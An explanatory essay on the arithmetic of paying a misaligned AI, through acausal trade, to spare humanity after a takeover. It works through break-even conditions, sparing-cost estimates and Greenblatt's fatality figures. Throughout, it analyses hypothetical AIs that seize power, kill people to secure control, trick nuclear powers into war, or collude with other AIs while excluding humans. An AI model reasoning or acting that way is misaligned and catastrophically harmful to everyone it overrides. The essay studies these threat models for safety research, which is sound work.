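# The arithmetic of paying a misaligned AI to spare humanity through acausal trade

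## The bargain and its break-even condition

An aligned AI does what its makers, on reflection, want. A misaligned AI has other goals, and AI safety researchers worry that one powerful enough to take control from humans might kill everyone because it had another use for the planet. Since the 2000s a small number of writers, mostly on internet forums, have discussed a way people might survive such a takeover. In some possible worlds, humanity builds an aligned AI and comes to control a large part of the universe. Humanity could then use a small share of its resources for whatever a misaligned AI in another world wants. That AI, predicting this, could spare the humans in its own world in return. The two worlds exchange no messages, so each side acts on its prediction of what the other will do.

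The standard example of a misaligned AI is one that wants as many paperclips as possible. Under the bargain, it leaves Earth alone and forgoes the paperclips it could have made there, while the winners elsewhere make a larger number for it. David Matolcsi set out a full proposal of this kind in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). Despite the title, he says in a footnote that the plan involves no trickery and describes it as "just us in more successful worlds paying for our salvation in unluckier worlds." Whether the winners can make enough paperclips to make the bargain worthwhile for the AI depends on five quantities, which fit into one inequality.

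### History

Matolcsi traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who proposed it in 2007 on SL4, an early mailing list about superintelligence. Nelson suggested publicly promising that if a friendly AI arrived, its owners would have it run copies of the rogue AI that might have arrived instead. They would let any copy that spared humanity finish the calculation it cared about, and switch off any copy that did not. A real rogue AI could not be sure that it wasn't one of the copies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name "anthropic capture". The EA Forum defines this as a control method in which an AI suspects that it is in a simulation and tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 13* lists it alongside boxing, which means minimizing an AI's contact with the outside world.

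In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects AI takeover to be lethal, argued that decision theory would not save anyone and that simulations would not fool a superintelligence. Matolcsi wrote the 2024 post in response. Soares and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied at length in the comments, and much of the arithmetic comes from that exchange.

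Matolcsi keeps Nelson's simulations but regards the scheme as basically the same thing as acausal trade. Soares thinks the simulations add nothing and that only the amount the survivors can pay matters. Matolcsi concedes this for an AI that simply adds up resources, since paying ten planets to each of a million simulated copies is equivalent to paying ten million planets once, but wants the simulations for AIs whose reasoning is messier.

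### Branches, measure and acausal trade

A branch is one course of history. On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, branches are real, so if an atom may or may not decay in the next hour, it decays in one branch and not in another. Other writers mean only the possible worlds in someone's prior, the probabilities a reasoner assigns before seeing the evidence. One commenter on Matolcsi's post thinks the bargain works on either reading, provided the agents choose their policies using that prior.

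Measure is the weight a branch gets when someone adds up outcomes across branches. If the atom has a one-in-four chance of decaying, the branches where it decays have a measure of 0.25, and a million paperclips that exist only there count for as much as 250,000 paperclips that exist everywhere. Measure is used like probability in these sums, but it can differ from a person's confidence. Someone may be 50% sure that humanity will solve alignment while believing that nearly all branches turn out the same way, without knowing which way. Soares's doubts about the trade start from this difference between measure and confidence.

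An agent values resources linearly if each extra unit is worth as much to it as the one before. A paperclip maximiser is a simple example, since it can make as many paperclips from the billionth galaxy as from the first.

LessWrong's wiki entry *Acausal trade* describes acausal trade as an arrangement in which each of two agents works out what the other wants and does it, so that both gain, even though they may be unable to communicate or affect each other at all. The entry illustrates this with two programs, one that values time and one that values space. Either might find itself running in a universe rich in the resource the other values, where it can do little for itself but a lot for the other. Suppose a time-rich universe is worth 10 to the time-lover when used on its behalf, a space-rich universe is worth only 1, and these values are reversed for the space-lover. Each program has an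 even chance of landing in either kind of universe. If each serves only itself, the time-lover averages 5.5. If each serves whichever program gains more from the universe it is in, the time-lover gets an average of 5 from its own work and 5 from the other's, for a total of 10. The space-lover does equally well, and each program can work this out without hearing from the other.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

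The bargain works only if the AI cares about what exists in branches it will never see. An argument on LessWrong for why it might is that people care about strangers in distant countries and about the suffering of the long dead. This shows that such caring is possible, but not that a given AI will have it. Some people don't, including a commenter under Matolcsi's post who reports caring intrinsically only about the real world. An AI like that would place no value on a payment in another branch, however large.

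Each side must also predict the other well enough. If the winners would pay whether or not the AI spared anyone, the AI could kill everyone and still collect the payment. Suppose the winners pay 90% of the AIs that spare people and, by mistake, 10% of those that don't. Sparing people then raises the AI's chance of payment by 80 percentage points, so the incentive is only four fifths of the payment offered. According to LessWrong, an AI that backed out at the last moment would not be paid, because a good enough predictor would have foreseen it.

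Finally, the AI has to act on the prediction. Causal decision theory ranks actions only by their effects, and killing the humans here has no effect on any other branch, so an AI that follows this theory takes the whole universe in its own branch. The trade needs an AI that reasons more like updateless decision theory, under which an agent chooses the policy that would do best across all the situations it might have been in. The first AI to take over may not reason this way. Matolcsi admits that an AI's interest in sparing people "doesn't necessarily imply that we actually get to live," and says the hope could fail if, for example, the AI finds the whole line of thought silly.

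### From Soares's rule to the break-even condition

Soares gave the simplest version of the calculation in the thread under Matolcsi's post. If humanity survives in 1/X of reality and offers the AI 1/Y of its universe there, the offer averages 1/(X × Y) of a universe across reality. The AI gains from accepting if that is more than it gives up by preserving the humans. For instance, if humanity survives in one tenth of reality and offers one ten-millionth of its universe, the offer averages one hundred-millionth of a universe, and the AI should be interested if it would give up less than that to preserve them.

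This is a good rule of thumb, but it makes two simplifications. It gives full weight to what the AI loses by sparing people, as though misaligned AIs controlled all of reality, and it assumes that the whole payment is useful to the AIs it is meant for. Relaxing both assumptions requires five symbols.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| w | winning share | measure of the branches where an aligned AI, or another willing payer, controls the resources |
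| m | losing share | measure of the branches where a misaligned AI is in control and the payers want people spared |
| f | payment fraction | fraction of a winning branch's resources spent on the goals of misaligned AIs |
| c | sparing cost | fraction of its own attainable resources that a misaligned AI gives up by leaving people alive |
| d | delivery factor | fraction of the payment's value that reaches the AIs it is meant for, from 0 to 1 |

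Assume that whoever controls a branch controls the same amount of resources, and call that amount 1. An AI that refuses the deal gets everything in the losing branches and nothing in the winning ones, because the winners foresee the refusal and keep their money. Its total is

m × 1 = m.

An AI that accepts gives up c in each losing branch, and the winners spend f on its goals, of which a fraction d is of use to it. Its total is

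m × (1 − c) + w × f × d.

Accepting is at least as good as refusing when the second total is no smaller than the first:

m − m × c + w × f × d ≥ m.

Taking m from both sides and moving the cost across leaves the break-even condition:

**w × f × d ≥ m × c.**

The left side is what the AI gains across branches and the right side is what it gives up. A commenter on Matolcsi's post described nearly the same condition, that the resources used to bail out intelligent life, weighted by measure across the multiverse, must exceed the weighted resources needed to keep the original civilisations going. Soares's rule is the special case where d is 1 and m is close to 1, with w = 1/X and f = 1/Y.

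The derivation treats the misaligned AIs as if they shared one goal, though real ones would want different things in different branches. The variable d accounts for the payers' difficulty in working out what to buy. The payment also has to come from outside the losing branches. In 2022, Soares objected to plans in which the AI gives humans part of the universe and they use that part to reward it. Matolcsi agrees that these plans fail, because humans can't pay the AI more than it gave them.

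Solving the condition for the payment gives f ≥ (m × c) / (w × d). Take w = 0.1, m = 0.9, d = 1 and c = 1 in 100 million. The last figure is Matolcsi's ceiling for the cost of a year's delay to the AI's expansion into space; Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) puts the likely cost of delay lower still, at well under one billionth. Then

f ≥ (0.9 × 0.00000001) / 0.1 = 0.00000009,

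or 9 parts in 100 million of each winning universe. Soares's rule would have asked for 10 parts.

In the thread, Greenblatt worked through the AI's side of the bargain with rounder numbers and two universes of equal measure. An AI that ignores the humans gets one universe. An AI that keeps them alive and happy loses less than 1/100 million of its own universe and gets 1/million of the other, for a total of about 1 + 1/million. With w equal to m, the break-even payment equals c, so this offer is more than 100 times that. Greenblatt chose the large margin to avoid a dispute over whether the payment was big enough, and thought that much less would probably do. Soares agreed that an offer above break-even is worth something to the AI, but asked how many other parties might be offering it something better.

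### Two ceilings on the payment

Nobody can spend more than everything, so f cannot exceed 1. If w × d is smaller than m × c, the deal fails however generous the winners are. Holding c at 1 in 100 million and d at 1, and letting misaligned AIs hold every branch the winners don't, the required payment climbs like this as winning branches get rarer:

| Winning share w | Payment needed from each winning universe |
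|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.1 | 9 in 100 million |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | practically all of it |
| 1 in a billion | about ten universes, which is impossible |

The bargain can work across a wide range of odds. Even if alignment succeeded in only one branch in a million, the survivors would keep 99% of what they had. But the bargain abruptly stops working when the share of successful branches gets too small. Soares guesses that successful branches with the same people in them as a doomed branch fall far below that point, with a share well under 2^-75.

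In most of these cases, the winners' willingness to pay limits the deal before their resources do. The deal clears if the least the AI would accept is no more than the most the winners would give. Suppose they would give at most 1 in 10 million, or 10 in 100 million. At w = 0.1 the AI needs 9 in 100 million, so the deal clears. At w = 0.05 it needs 19 in 100 million, so the deal fails, even though the winners have many times that much.

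### Why both sides can gain

Trade helps both parties when they value the same things differently. To an AI with linear value, Earth is worth what the AI could make from its matter, plus whatever it would lose by working around the inhabitants. It doesn't prefer Earth to any other planet of the same size. Many people value a living Earth, with their friends and children on it, far more than a few distant, uninhabited planets. The AI would prefer the distant planets if there were enough of them.

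The payers' side has a condition of its own. They give up w × f and get people spared in a share m of branches, so they come out ahead if w × f is less than m times what a spared Earth is worth to them, measured as a fraction of a universe. Set beside the AI's condition, this leaves room for a deal whenever a spared Earth is worth more to the payers than c / d. The shares w and m drop out. When winning branches are scarce each has more lost Earths to pay for, but it also gets more of them spared, and the bill and the benefit rise together until the payment runs into one of the ceilings. (This assumes that the payers value the thousandth spared Earth as much as the first, which real payers may not.)

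Payers who value resources linearly, as the AI does, have no reason to take part. To them a spared Earth is worth the resources its people get to use, which cannot be more than the AI gives up to spare them. These payers would at best break even, and any loss in delivery would leave them worse off. Matolcsi accepts that a total utilitarian, someone who ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare in them, should regard the trade as a bad deal, because the planets handed to a paperclip maximiser could have held flourishing lives. Soares goes further and guesses that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, which would rule out the trade even with no transaction costs.

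Matolcsi answers that plenty of people are not total utilitarians, and that many find it obviously worth leaving a few extra planets unused in the winning worlds to save Earth in the losing ones. The post cites no survey, but Matolcsi's own view shows that such people exist. The deal also doesn't need everyone's agreement, because as long as individuals in the winning branches control some resources, those who want to contribute can do so without the utilitarians.

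## What sparing Earth costs an AI already in control

The price of the bargain depends first on the sparing cost, c, which is the fraction of its resources the AI would give up by sparing Earth. Most published estimates of c lie between one part in a trillion and one part in ten million, but they are hard to compare because they are fractions of different totals. Losing one part in five billion of the reachable universe is a far greater loss than losing one part in two billion of the Sun's light, even though the fractions are similar, because the reachable universe gives off about 10^20 times as much light as the Sun.

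These estimates assume the AI is already in control. Before then, sparing people might also reduce its chance of gaining control, which could be a far larger loss than those estimated here.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

An AI that wanted as much energy as possible could surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere or Dyson swarm). Earth would go dark and freeze unless the AI left a gap for it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated how much energy the AI would give up by leaving that gap.

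Sunlight spreads out in all directions, so at Earth's distance it covers a sphere with a radius of about 1.5 × 10^11 metres. Earth catches whatever falls on a disc of its own radius, about 6.4 × 10^6 metres. Its share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

π × (6.4 × 10^6)² / (4π × (1.5 × 10^11)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10,

or about 1 part in 2.2 billion.

Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, in reply to people who expect a superintelligence to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. The same fraction of Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18. He could spend that on something he wanted, but he won't give it to a stranger just because he can easily afford it. Yudkowsky adds that the people of Earth couldn't trade for the sunlight, since an AI would probably get more from using it directly than from anything they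 could make with it. The acausal bargain avoids this problem because the payment comes from another branch and doesn't depend on what people can do with Earth's sunlight.

Yudkowsky's figure is a share of one star's output, and an AI that expands into space will have many stars. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the sunlight falling on Earth at 2 × 10^17 watts and the starlight within reach of an expanding civilisation at 4 × 10^46 watts. For an AI that eventually collects all of it, Earth's sunlight costs

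(2 × 10^17) / (4 × 10^46) = 5 × 10^-30.

If Arnault's fortune stood for the reachable universe, Earth's sunlight would be worth less than a billionth of a billionth of a dollar. The planet's matter would be worth more, though still very little. Ord estimates that there are between 10^21 and 10^23 stars in reach, with half the Sun's mass on average. Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass, so its mass is at most 6 × 10^-27 of the stars' combined mass.

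The gap in the swarm may have to be much bigger than Earth's disc. If the collectors hang still, held up by the pressure of sunlight, a single fixed gap would light Earth for only a few minutes a year as it orbits, so the AI would have to leave a whole ring open. Seen from the Sun, Earth's radius spans an angle of about 4.3 × 10^-5 radians. A band reaching that far above and below the plane of Earth's orbit covers about 4 × 10^-5 of the sphere, roughly 100,000 times as much as the single gap. Collectors that follow Earth, or turn edge-on as it passes, avoid nearly all of this extra loss of sunlight.

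Both figures treat the Sun as a point of light, which is a poor approximation here because the Sun is about 110 times as wide as Earth. If the collectors were at Mercury's distance, someone on Earth would see only a tiny part of the Sun's disc through the small gap. A gap that showed the whole disc would cover about 1.4 × 10^-5 of the sphere, and a fixed ring that did the same would cover about 0.7%. Most of the light escaping through such a gap would miss Earth, so the AI could catch it with a second layer of collectors farther out, reducing its loss back towards Yudkowsky's figure.

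The AI would also have to aim its waste heat away from Earth or put up a shield. Solar collectors inside Earth's orbit would give off most of the energy they absorbed as infrared radiation, and Earth could receive about as much power from them as it does from the Sun. The heat a planet radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature, so doubling what Earth takes in would warm it by nearly 50 °C.

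None of this matters much to an AI that can collect starlight from across the universe, since even 0.7% of the Sun's output is less than 10^-22 of the starlight in reach. It matters more to an AI that stays in the solar system, where the Sun supplies nearly all its energy. Such an AI could still give up less sunlight by keeping people alive and letting the rest of the biosphere die. A human body runs on about 100 watts, and Yudkowsky notes that 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone alive, which is about 2 × 10^-15 of the Sun's output.

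The loss of sunlight also comes late. In the thread under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a commenter pointed out that an AI could put off killing anyone until it was able to check whether the trade was real. If it wasn't, the AI could kill everyone then and never give up the sunlight. But it would already have used resources to keep people alive during its early growth, and a reply in the thread said that most of the expected loss would come from that period.

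### What a year of delay costs

An AI that spares Earth would at first lose mostly time. The fastest way to send probes into space might be to turn all of Earth into a factory for building them, which Matolcsi accepts would plausibly leave it uninhabitable. Heat alone could do this. Because the heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, an industry that gave off 1% as much heat as Earth gets from the Sun would warm the planet by about 0.6 °C. That industry would use more than 150 times the 12 trillion watts that Ord gives for humanity today. An industry 100 times larger would warm Earth by nearly 50 °C. An AI that wanted people to survive would have to stop well before that point and build the rest of its industry elsewhere, which would take time.

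An AI that sets out later can reach fewer galaxies, because space is expanding and groups of galaxies are moving apart. Under the standard cosmological model this expansion is speeding up, so even a probe that travels forever can't reach the most distant galaxies, which recede too fast. Ord calculates that light leaving Earth now could eventually reach galaxies currently up to 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance.

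Now suppose the light leaves a year later. It misses the first year of the journey, when it would have covered one light year on a map of where the galaxies are today. (Later years of travel cover less of this map, because space has stretched in the meantime.) The limit of its range therefore moves in by one light year. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so trimming one light year from the radius removes about three times that fraction of the volume:

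3 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10^-10.

This is about 1 part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds it to 1 in 5 billion, or three galaxies for every year of delay.

Three galaxies is a tiny share of the total, even though thousands of stars slip out of reach every second. Ord finds that waiting a million years would shrink the reachable volume by only 1 part in 5,000, and that it would take 50 million years to lose 1%. The galaxies lost first are also the ones an AI would have reached last. A civilisation travelling at nearly the speed of light gets to 99% of the reachable galaxies within 100 billion years, and those at the edge take longer.

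Slower probes don't change the proportion lost by much. At half the speed of light, the AI can reach only half as far, but a year's delay shortens its range by half a light year instead of a whole one. Ord finds similar percentage losses for speeds between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. The calculation depends on the standard model of cosmology. If the expansion of space turned out not to be accelerating, this limit on range might not exist, and somebody would have to recalculate the loss from delay.

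### Rival civilisations

The AI would lose more by waiting if other civilisations are expanding towards Earth, because each year of delay lets them take space it could have had. Matolcsi argues that the nearest ones are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, one of them would already have conquered Earth. This distance is the basis for the ceiling of 1 in 100 million on the loss from a year's delay.

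The post gives no derivation for the ceiling, but one light year out of 100 million along a straight line produces it. In three dimensions the loss is larger. Suppose the AI could fill a sphere with a radius R of 100 million light years, and a year's delay costs it an outer shell one light year thick. The shell is

(4πR² × 1) / (4/3 × πR³) = 3/R

of the sphere, which comes to 3 in 100 million. It might be more realistic to have the AI and its rivals expand towards each other at the same speed and meet halfway. The AI then loses half a light year from a sphere with a radius of 50 million light years, and the fraction is the same. So Matolcsi's "at most" is too low by a factor of three if rivals surround Earth at that distance. It could still hold if there are rivals on one side and none nearby on the others.

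The fraction is higher than Ord's because the total is smaller. A sphere 100 million light years in radius has about 2 ten-millionths of the reachable universe's volume, or roughly 4,500 galaxies. Losing 3 in 100 million of those each year is about a ten-thousandth of one galaxy, compared with three galaxies a year when there are no rivals. These figures are rough, since Ord treats matter as evenly spread only above about 300 million light years. The higher fraction still applies to the bargain, because the winners would start from the same Earth and meet the same neighbours, so the resources they could offer would also be smaller.

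Rivals may well be farther away than this. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations and the cosmological expansion* (2015) models how often expanding civilisations appear. If humanity arrived at the average time, the highest rate it gives is 0.055 new civilisations per billion years in each cubic billion light years. At that rate, the expected number starting within 100 million light years of Earth over ten billion years would be about 0.002. This is only a rough check, because a civilisation that started farther away could have expanded closer by now. With rivals a billion light years away, the shell calculation gives a loss of 3 parts in a billion for a year's delay.

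### Estimates of the total

In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed that an AI would gain between 1 in a trillion and 1 in a billion of its resources by killing everyone. The largest part of this gain was the time saved by not having to keep Earth livable, which Christiano put closer to a month than a year. If an AI advanced extremely fast, as in a view associated with MIRI, Christiano thought the saving would be hours or days. The energy the AI could get by consuming the biosphere was negligible by comparison. Christiano also thought a moderately advanced civilisation could make serious trouble from surviving humans extremely unlikely using much less than 1 in a trillion of its resources.

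At Ord's rate, a month's delay loses the AI about 1.5 × 10^-11 of the reachable universe, which is well inside the range. The low end, 1 in a trillion, corresponds to about two days of delay, and the high end to five and a half years. If the AI had rivals 100 million light years away on all sides, the loss from a month's delay would be 2.5 in a billion, slightly above the range.

Greenblatt's numbers in the 2024 thread under Matolcsi's post are higher, from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 million. Greenblatt gave them to correct the post's repeated references to a few planets. They describe the payment needed to save people, which may include a margin over the AI's actual cost. The upper figure is generous if delay matters only because it slows expansion, since it would cover about 550 years of delay at Ord's rate. If the AI had close rivals on every side, it would cover a little over three years.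 Greenblatt also warned that the payment would have to be much larger if the payers wanted to change how the AI took over, or if several AIs were competing so fiercely that none could wait without losing too much.

In 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates a delay of probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and distinguishes several ways of keeping people alive. Preserving Earth's environment would use the most resources, though probably still under one billionth of what the AI has. Letting the oceans boil and keeping people in shelters would use less. Scanning their brains and running them as software might use around one trillionth. So c depends partly on what the payers count as sparing someone. Many people would accept the shelter only as a last resort, and some would regard the scan as death.

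In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin disagrees with the notes about how people would die. Levin expects humans to fight back and thinks runaway industry is unlikely to kill them merely as a side effect. If that's right, the cost of keeping Earth livable matters less than what the AI stands to gain or lose in the fight.

Another commenter on Matolcsi's post thought these figures were far too low, arguing that an AI that couldn't convert its home planet into the ideal starting base would lose "some non-trivial fraction of the future." Delay alone would have to be very long to cause such a large loss. At Ord's rate, the AI would have to wait 50 million years to lose 1%. Even with rivals 100 million light years away on all sides, it would have to wait more than 300,000 years. A permanent handicap could cause a loss that large, since probes that were always 1% slower would reach about 3% less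 volume, because volume depends on the cube of the distance. But an AI that can build in the rest of the solar system has no obvious reason to settle for slower probes.

Matolcsi replied that the ceiling would fail only if sparing people delayed the AI by a surprisingly long time, more than a year. The commenter then conceded that an AI whose victory was guaranteed might not lose much by sparing people, but maintained that it still wouldn't be worth it. The commenter attributed much of the loss to threats the AI would face before it was safe.

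### Impatient AIs

Everything so far assumes that the AI doesn't mind waiting. If it values things less the later they come, its loss from delay can be many orders of magnitude larger.

Take an AI that discounts the future by 1% a year, so that a paperclip next year is worth 1/1.01 of a paperclip now. A year's delay pushes back everything it will ever make, and the cost is

c = 1 − 1/1.01 ≈ 0.0099,

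or about 1% of all the value it expects. That is more than 50 million times the loss from cosmic expansion. A month's delay costs this AI about 0.08%. The discount rate doesn't have to be anywhere near 1% to matter, either. At one part in a billion per year, it would already cost the AI about five times as much as the galaxies it lost.

If sparing Earth costs the AI 1%, then with w = 0.1, m = 0.9 and d = 1, the winners would have to spend about 9% of each winning universe to break even. With w = 0.01, they would have to spend 98%.

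An impatient AI also values distant resources much less. If it discounts at 1% a year, anything it can't use for a thousand years is worth about 1/20,000 of its immediate value, and galaxies billions of light years away are worth practically nothing. If it measures time in the same way across branches, a payment that arrives a century late also loses nearly two thirds of its value. In a comment, Greenblatt raises discounting as a further downside of delay but notes that it's unclear how it would work once simulations and other branches are involved.

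A small motive to keep people alive could fail because the AI is impatient, because it is in an industrial race with other AIs, or because it never gets around to acting on so minor a priority. Redwood Research puts the chance that something of this kind applies at about 20%. It also points out that impatience usually makes a takeover less likely. An impatient AI gains less from a prize it must wait for and has more reason to take a deal with humans now.

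For some AIs, the loss from delay is also smaller than the standard figures. Matolcsi mentions that an AI might not care much about one more star system at the edge of the universe. An AI with a bounded goal, such as completing one large project, may have more resources than it needs, so losing the last few galaxies would hardly matter to it.

### Pausing, or building elsewhere

Matolcsi suggests that keeping Earth livable might not slow an AI down at all, because it may want to pause before expanding anyway. Probes sent to distant galaxies will be hard to control, so a sensible AI would first want to be sure that they and its other successors shared its goals. It might also want to think through questions about simulations and acausal trade. If this pause lasted longer than the extra construction time needed to keep Earth livable, sparing people would add no delay.

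Ord's numbers support waiting, at least for a patient AI. A year's delay loses it 1 part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, so Ord calculates that a year of preparation is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by the same proportion. Faster spacecraft or better use of each galaxy would also justify the wait. A year of checking would plausibly achieve at least that much. But if the AI could think faster and finish the same checks sooner by covering Earth in data centres, sparing people would still slow it down.

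The other suggestion is to build the industrial base on Mars or somewhere else off Earth. Spacecraft today take around seven months to reach Mars, so the trip alone would take longer than the month that Christiano and Greenblatt allow. The Moon is only days away. An AI could also keep using Earth at a level people could survive while it set up elsewhere, and the delay would then be how much longer this took than growing at full speed on Earth.

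Neither suggestion does much for an AI that discounts by 1% a year. It has less reason to pause, and even a month spent moving its factories costs it far more than the patient AI would lose in a million years. (A million years costs the patient AI 0.02%, and the month costs the impatient one 0.08%.)

### The sparing cost under each assumption

The figures in the rows below are shares of different totals, so a figure can be used in the break-even condition only if the payment is a share of the same kind of total.

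| Assumption | Share of what | Sparing cost c |
|---|---|---|
| Earth keeps its sunlight through a gap that follows it | the Sun's output | 4.5 × 10^-10 |
| Earth keeps its sunlight through a fixed ring, treating the Sun as a point | the Sun's output | about 4 × 10^-5 |
| Earth keeps its sunlight and the AI expands as far as it can | starlight in the reachable universe | about 5 × 10^-30 |
| One month's delay, no rivals | the reachable universe | about 1.5 × 10^-11 |
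| One year's delay, no rivals | the reachable universe | about 2 × 10^-10 |
| One year's delay, rivals at 100 million light years, Matolcsi's ceiling | what the AI can reach before its rivals | 1 × 10^-8 |
| The same, by the shell calculation with rivals on every side | what the AI can reach before its rivals | 3 × 10^-8 |
| Christiano's 2023 range | the AI's resources | 10^-12 to 10^-9 |
| Greenblatt's 2024 range, given as a payment | the payers' resources | 10^-9 to 10^-7 |
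| Preserving Earth, Redwood Research | the AIs' eventual resources | probably below 10^-9 |
| Keeping people only as software, Redwood Research | the AIs' eventual resources | around 10^-12 |
| One month's delay, AI discounts by 1% a year | everything the AI expects, discounted | about 0.0008 |
| One year's delay, AI discounts by 1% a year | everything the AI expects, discounted | about 0.01 |

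## What sparing people costs during the takeover itself

An AI that is still fighting for control or hiding its plans gets nothing if it loses. Even a slightly lower chance of winning can therefore be worse for it than a million years of delay.

### Restraint as a lost chance of winning

Suppose an AI would take over with probability p if it used whatever methods worked best, and with probability p − Δ if it avoided killing people. Restraint cuts its expected winnings from p to p − Δ, so the fraction it gives up is

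c = Δ / p.

If the AI is nearly certain to win, p is close to 1 and c roughly equals the drop in its probability of winning. A drop from 99.9% to 99.8% reduces its expected gain by about 1 part in 1,000, which is 100,000 times Matolcsi's ceiling of 1 part in 100 million for a year's delay. If the AI has only an even chance of winning, the same drop of 0.1 percentage points reduces its expected gain by 1 part in 500.

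With w = 0.1, m = 0.9 and d = 1, the break-even payment rises from 9 parts in 100 million to 0.9% of each winning universe if c is 1 in 1,000. With w = 0.01, the winners would have to hand over about 10%. If fewer than about 1 branch in 1,000 is a winning one, even handing over their entire universes would not be enough.

The 0.1% is only an illustration. In the thread under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt warned about changing an AI's takeover plan but gave no figure beyond "much more" than 1 in 10 million.

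The same calculation can be run in reverse to find how large a drop in its chance of winning an AI should accept for a given payment. Matolcsi thinks the winners could easily set aside 1 part in 10 million of their resources. With w = 0.1, that compensates an AI for a drop of about 1 in 90 million. If killing people improves its odds by more than that, the AI does better by killing them and forgoing the payment. An AI in the middle of a takeover could hardly estimate its odds that precisely.

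Matolcsi concedes that the promise of payment might not protect people during the takeover itself. An AI in a hurry to beat humans or other AIs might find weapons of mass destruction the quickest and surest way to win. It would know that the payers would reduce its reward for each death, but the reduction would be negligible next to a better chance of taking the universe. Matolcsi expects that the AI wouldn't bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but that the promise of payment wouldn't stop it from bombing the United States if doing so brought it closer to control.

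Restraint on this scale also requires more from the payers, who can make a deal only if they value a spared Earth at more than c / d, which is now a thousandth of a universe, or about 20 million galaxies by Ord's count. Galaxies that slip out of reach while an AI waits are lost to everyone, but when a takeover fails, someone else keeps the branch. If humans keep it, payers who value human control of other branches gain about as much as they give up, but they don't if another misaligned AI takes it.

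Killing people may not help the AI, in which case it gives up nothing by sparing them. Greenblatt points out that coups are often surprisingly bloodless, that an AI might want human allies for a while, and that mass killing could provoke a stronger response from the survivors. An AI that can build up power quietly might do better to wait. A commenter objected that coup leaders spare people because they want someone to rule, which an AI doesn't need. Greenblatt replied that rulers of countries that live off mineral wealth also need very few of their citizens.

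### People who could build a rival

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that anyone the AI leaves alive might build another AI. Humans alone might be unable to challenge a superintelligence, but a second superintelligence could, and people who have just built one could build another. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring people clever enough to look for ways around the monitoring.

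A commenter on Matolcsi's post similarly argued that each extra year Earth stays habitable is another year in which someone could build a hostile AI or an asteroid could hit. Matolcsi agreed that a takeover could be very violent until the AI was secure enough to prevent rivals, but didn't see how hunting down everyone in Argentina would be an important step. The proposed deal also lets the AI stop people from building other dangerous AIs.

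How much this adds to c depends on how well the AI can police people. If sparing them carries a chance r of losing everything to a new rival, c is at least r. The AI must keep r under 1 in 100 million for this expected loss to be smaller than the loss from a year's delay. In his reply to Soares, Christiano put the risk well below 1 in a billion, even for a moderately advanced civilisation. Another commenter imagined several superintelligent AIs guarding each person, and thought they need not use much more energy than the person's body does.

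These replies describe an AI that already has a large industry. A new AI running in data centres that people own and can switch off has no such police force. One commenter suggested that it could wreck human technology instead of killing everyone, since people without computers or factories won't build a superintelligence soon. The commenter admitted that most people depend on global supply chains to stay alive, so this might be as bad for them as being killed outright.

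### Races between AIs

Christiano thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Moving a few days faster barely increases the AIs' total resources, but it can give one of them a much larger share.

Suppose two equally strong AIs each double their industry every week, and eventually divide the universe in proportion to their size. If one pauses for three days to move people to safety, its industry falls to 74% of its rival's and its share drops from 50% to about 43%. It has given up 15% of what it would have had. If both pause, each keeps its half, and cosmic expansion costs them only about 1.5 parts in a trillion. (The weekly doubling is made up. Slower growth would make the pause cheaper, but it would still cost far more than the lost galaxies.)

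Two AIs that could trust each other to pause could therefore spare people while giving up almost nothing. If they can't trust each other, the payers have to cover the 15%. But cooperation among AIs doesn't guarantee that people benefit. One commenter under Soares's post thought the AIs might agree on how to divide everything and leave humanity out of the negotiations.

Rivalry between AIs also makes reckless plans more attractive. A commenter on Greenblatt's later notes worried that an AI might trick nuclear powers into a war and rebuild with the surviving robots, especially if it feared another AI would move first. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, or up to about two billion people.

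### Greenblatt's estimates of how many die

In the September 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated that if misaligned AIs took effectively all power, about half of everyone alive would die, in expectation, with a 25% chance of extinction. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but they are useful here because they give separate figures for each way people could die.

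| Cause of death | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction | Share of people who die, in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AIs' industry makes Earth unlivable | 25% | 15% | about 30% |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | no figure | 5% | about 25% |
| The AIs want to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition | 8% | 4% | no figure |
| All causes | no figure | about 25% | about 50% |

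Takeover deaths include people killed in failed attempts and people killed after a takeover because the AI's hold on power is still shaky. Greenblatt thinks the takeover could kill most people or almost nobody. A weaker AI is more likely to need mass killing, and if there are many rogue AIs, it is more likely that at least one would benefit from something like a pandemic.

A small motive to keep people alive helps mainly against industrial expansion, because that is where sparing them is cheap. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AIs have such a motive. Allowing for the 20% chance that it isn't enough gives

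0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68,

or about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and works. Greenblatt then makes some allowance for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, which brings the chance of mass death from industry down to 25%.

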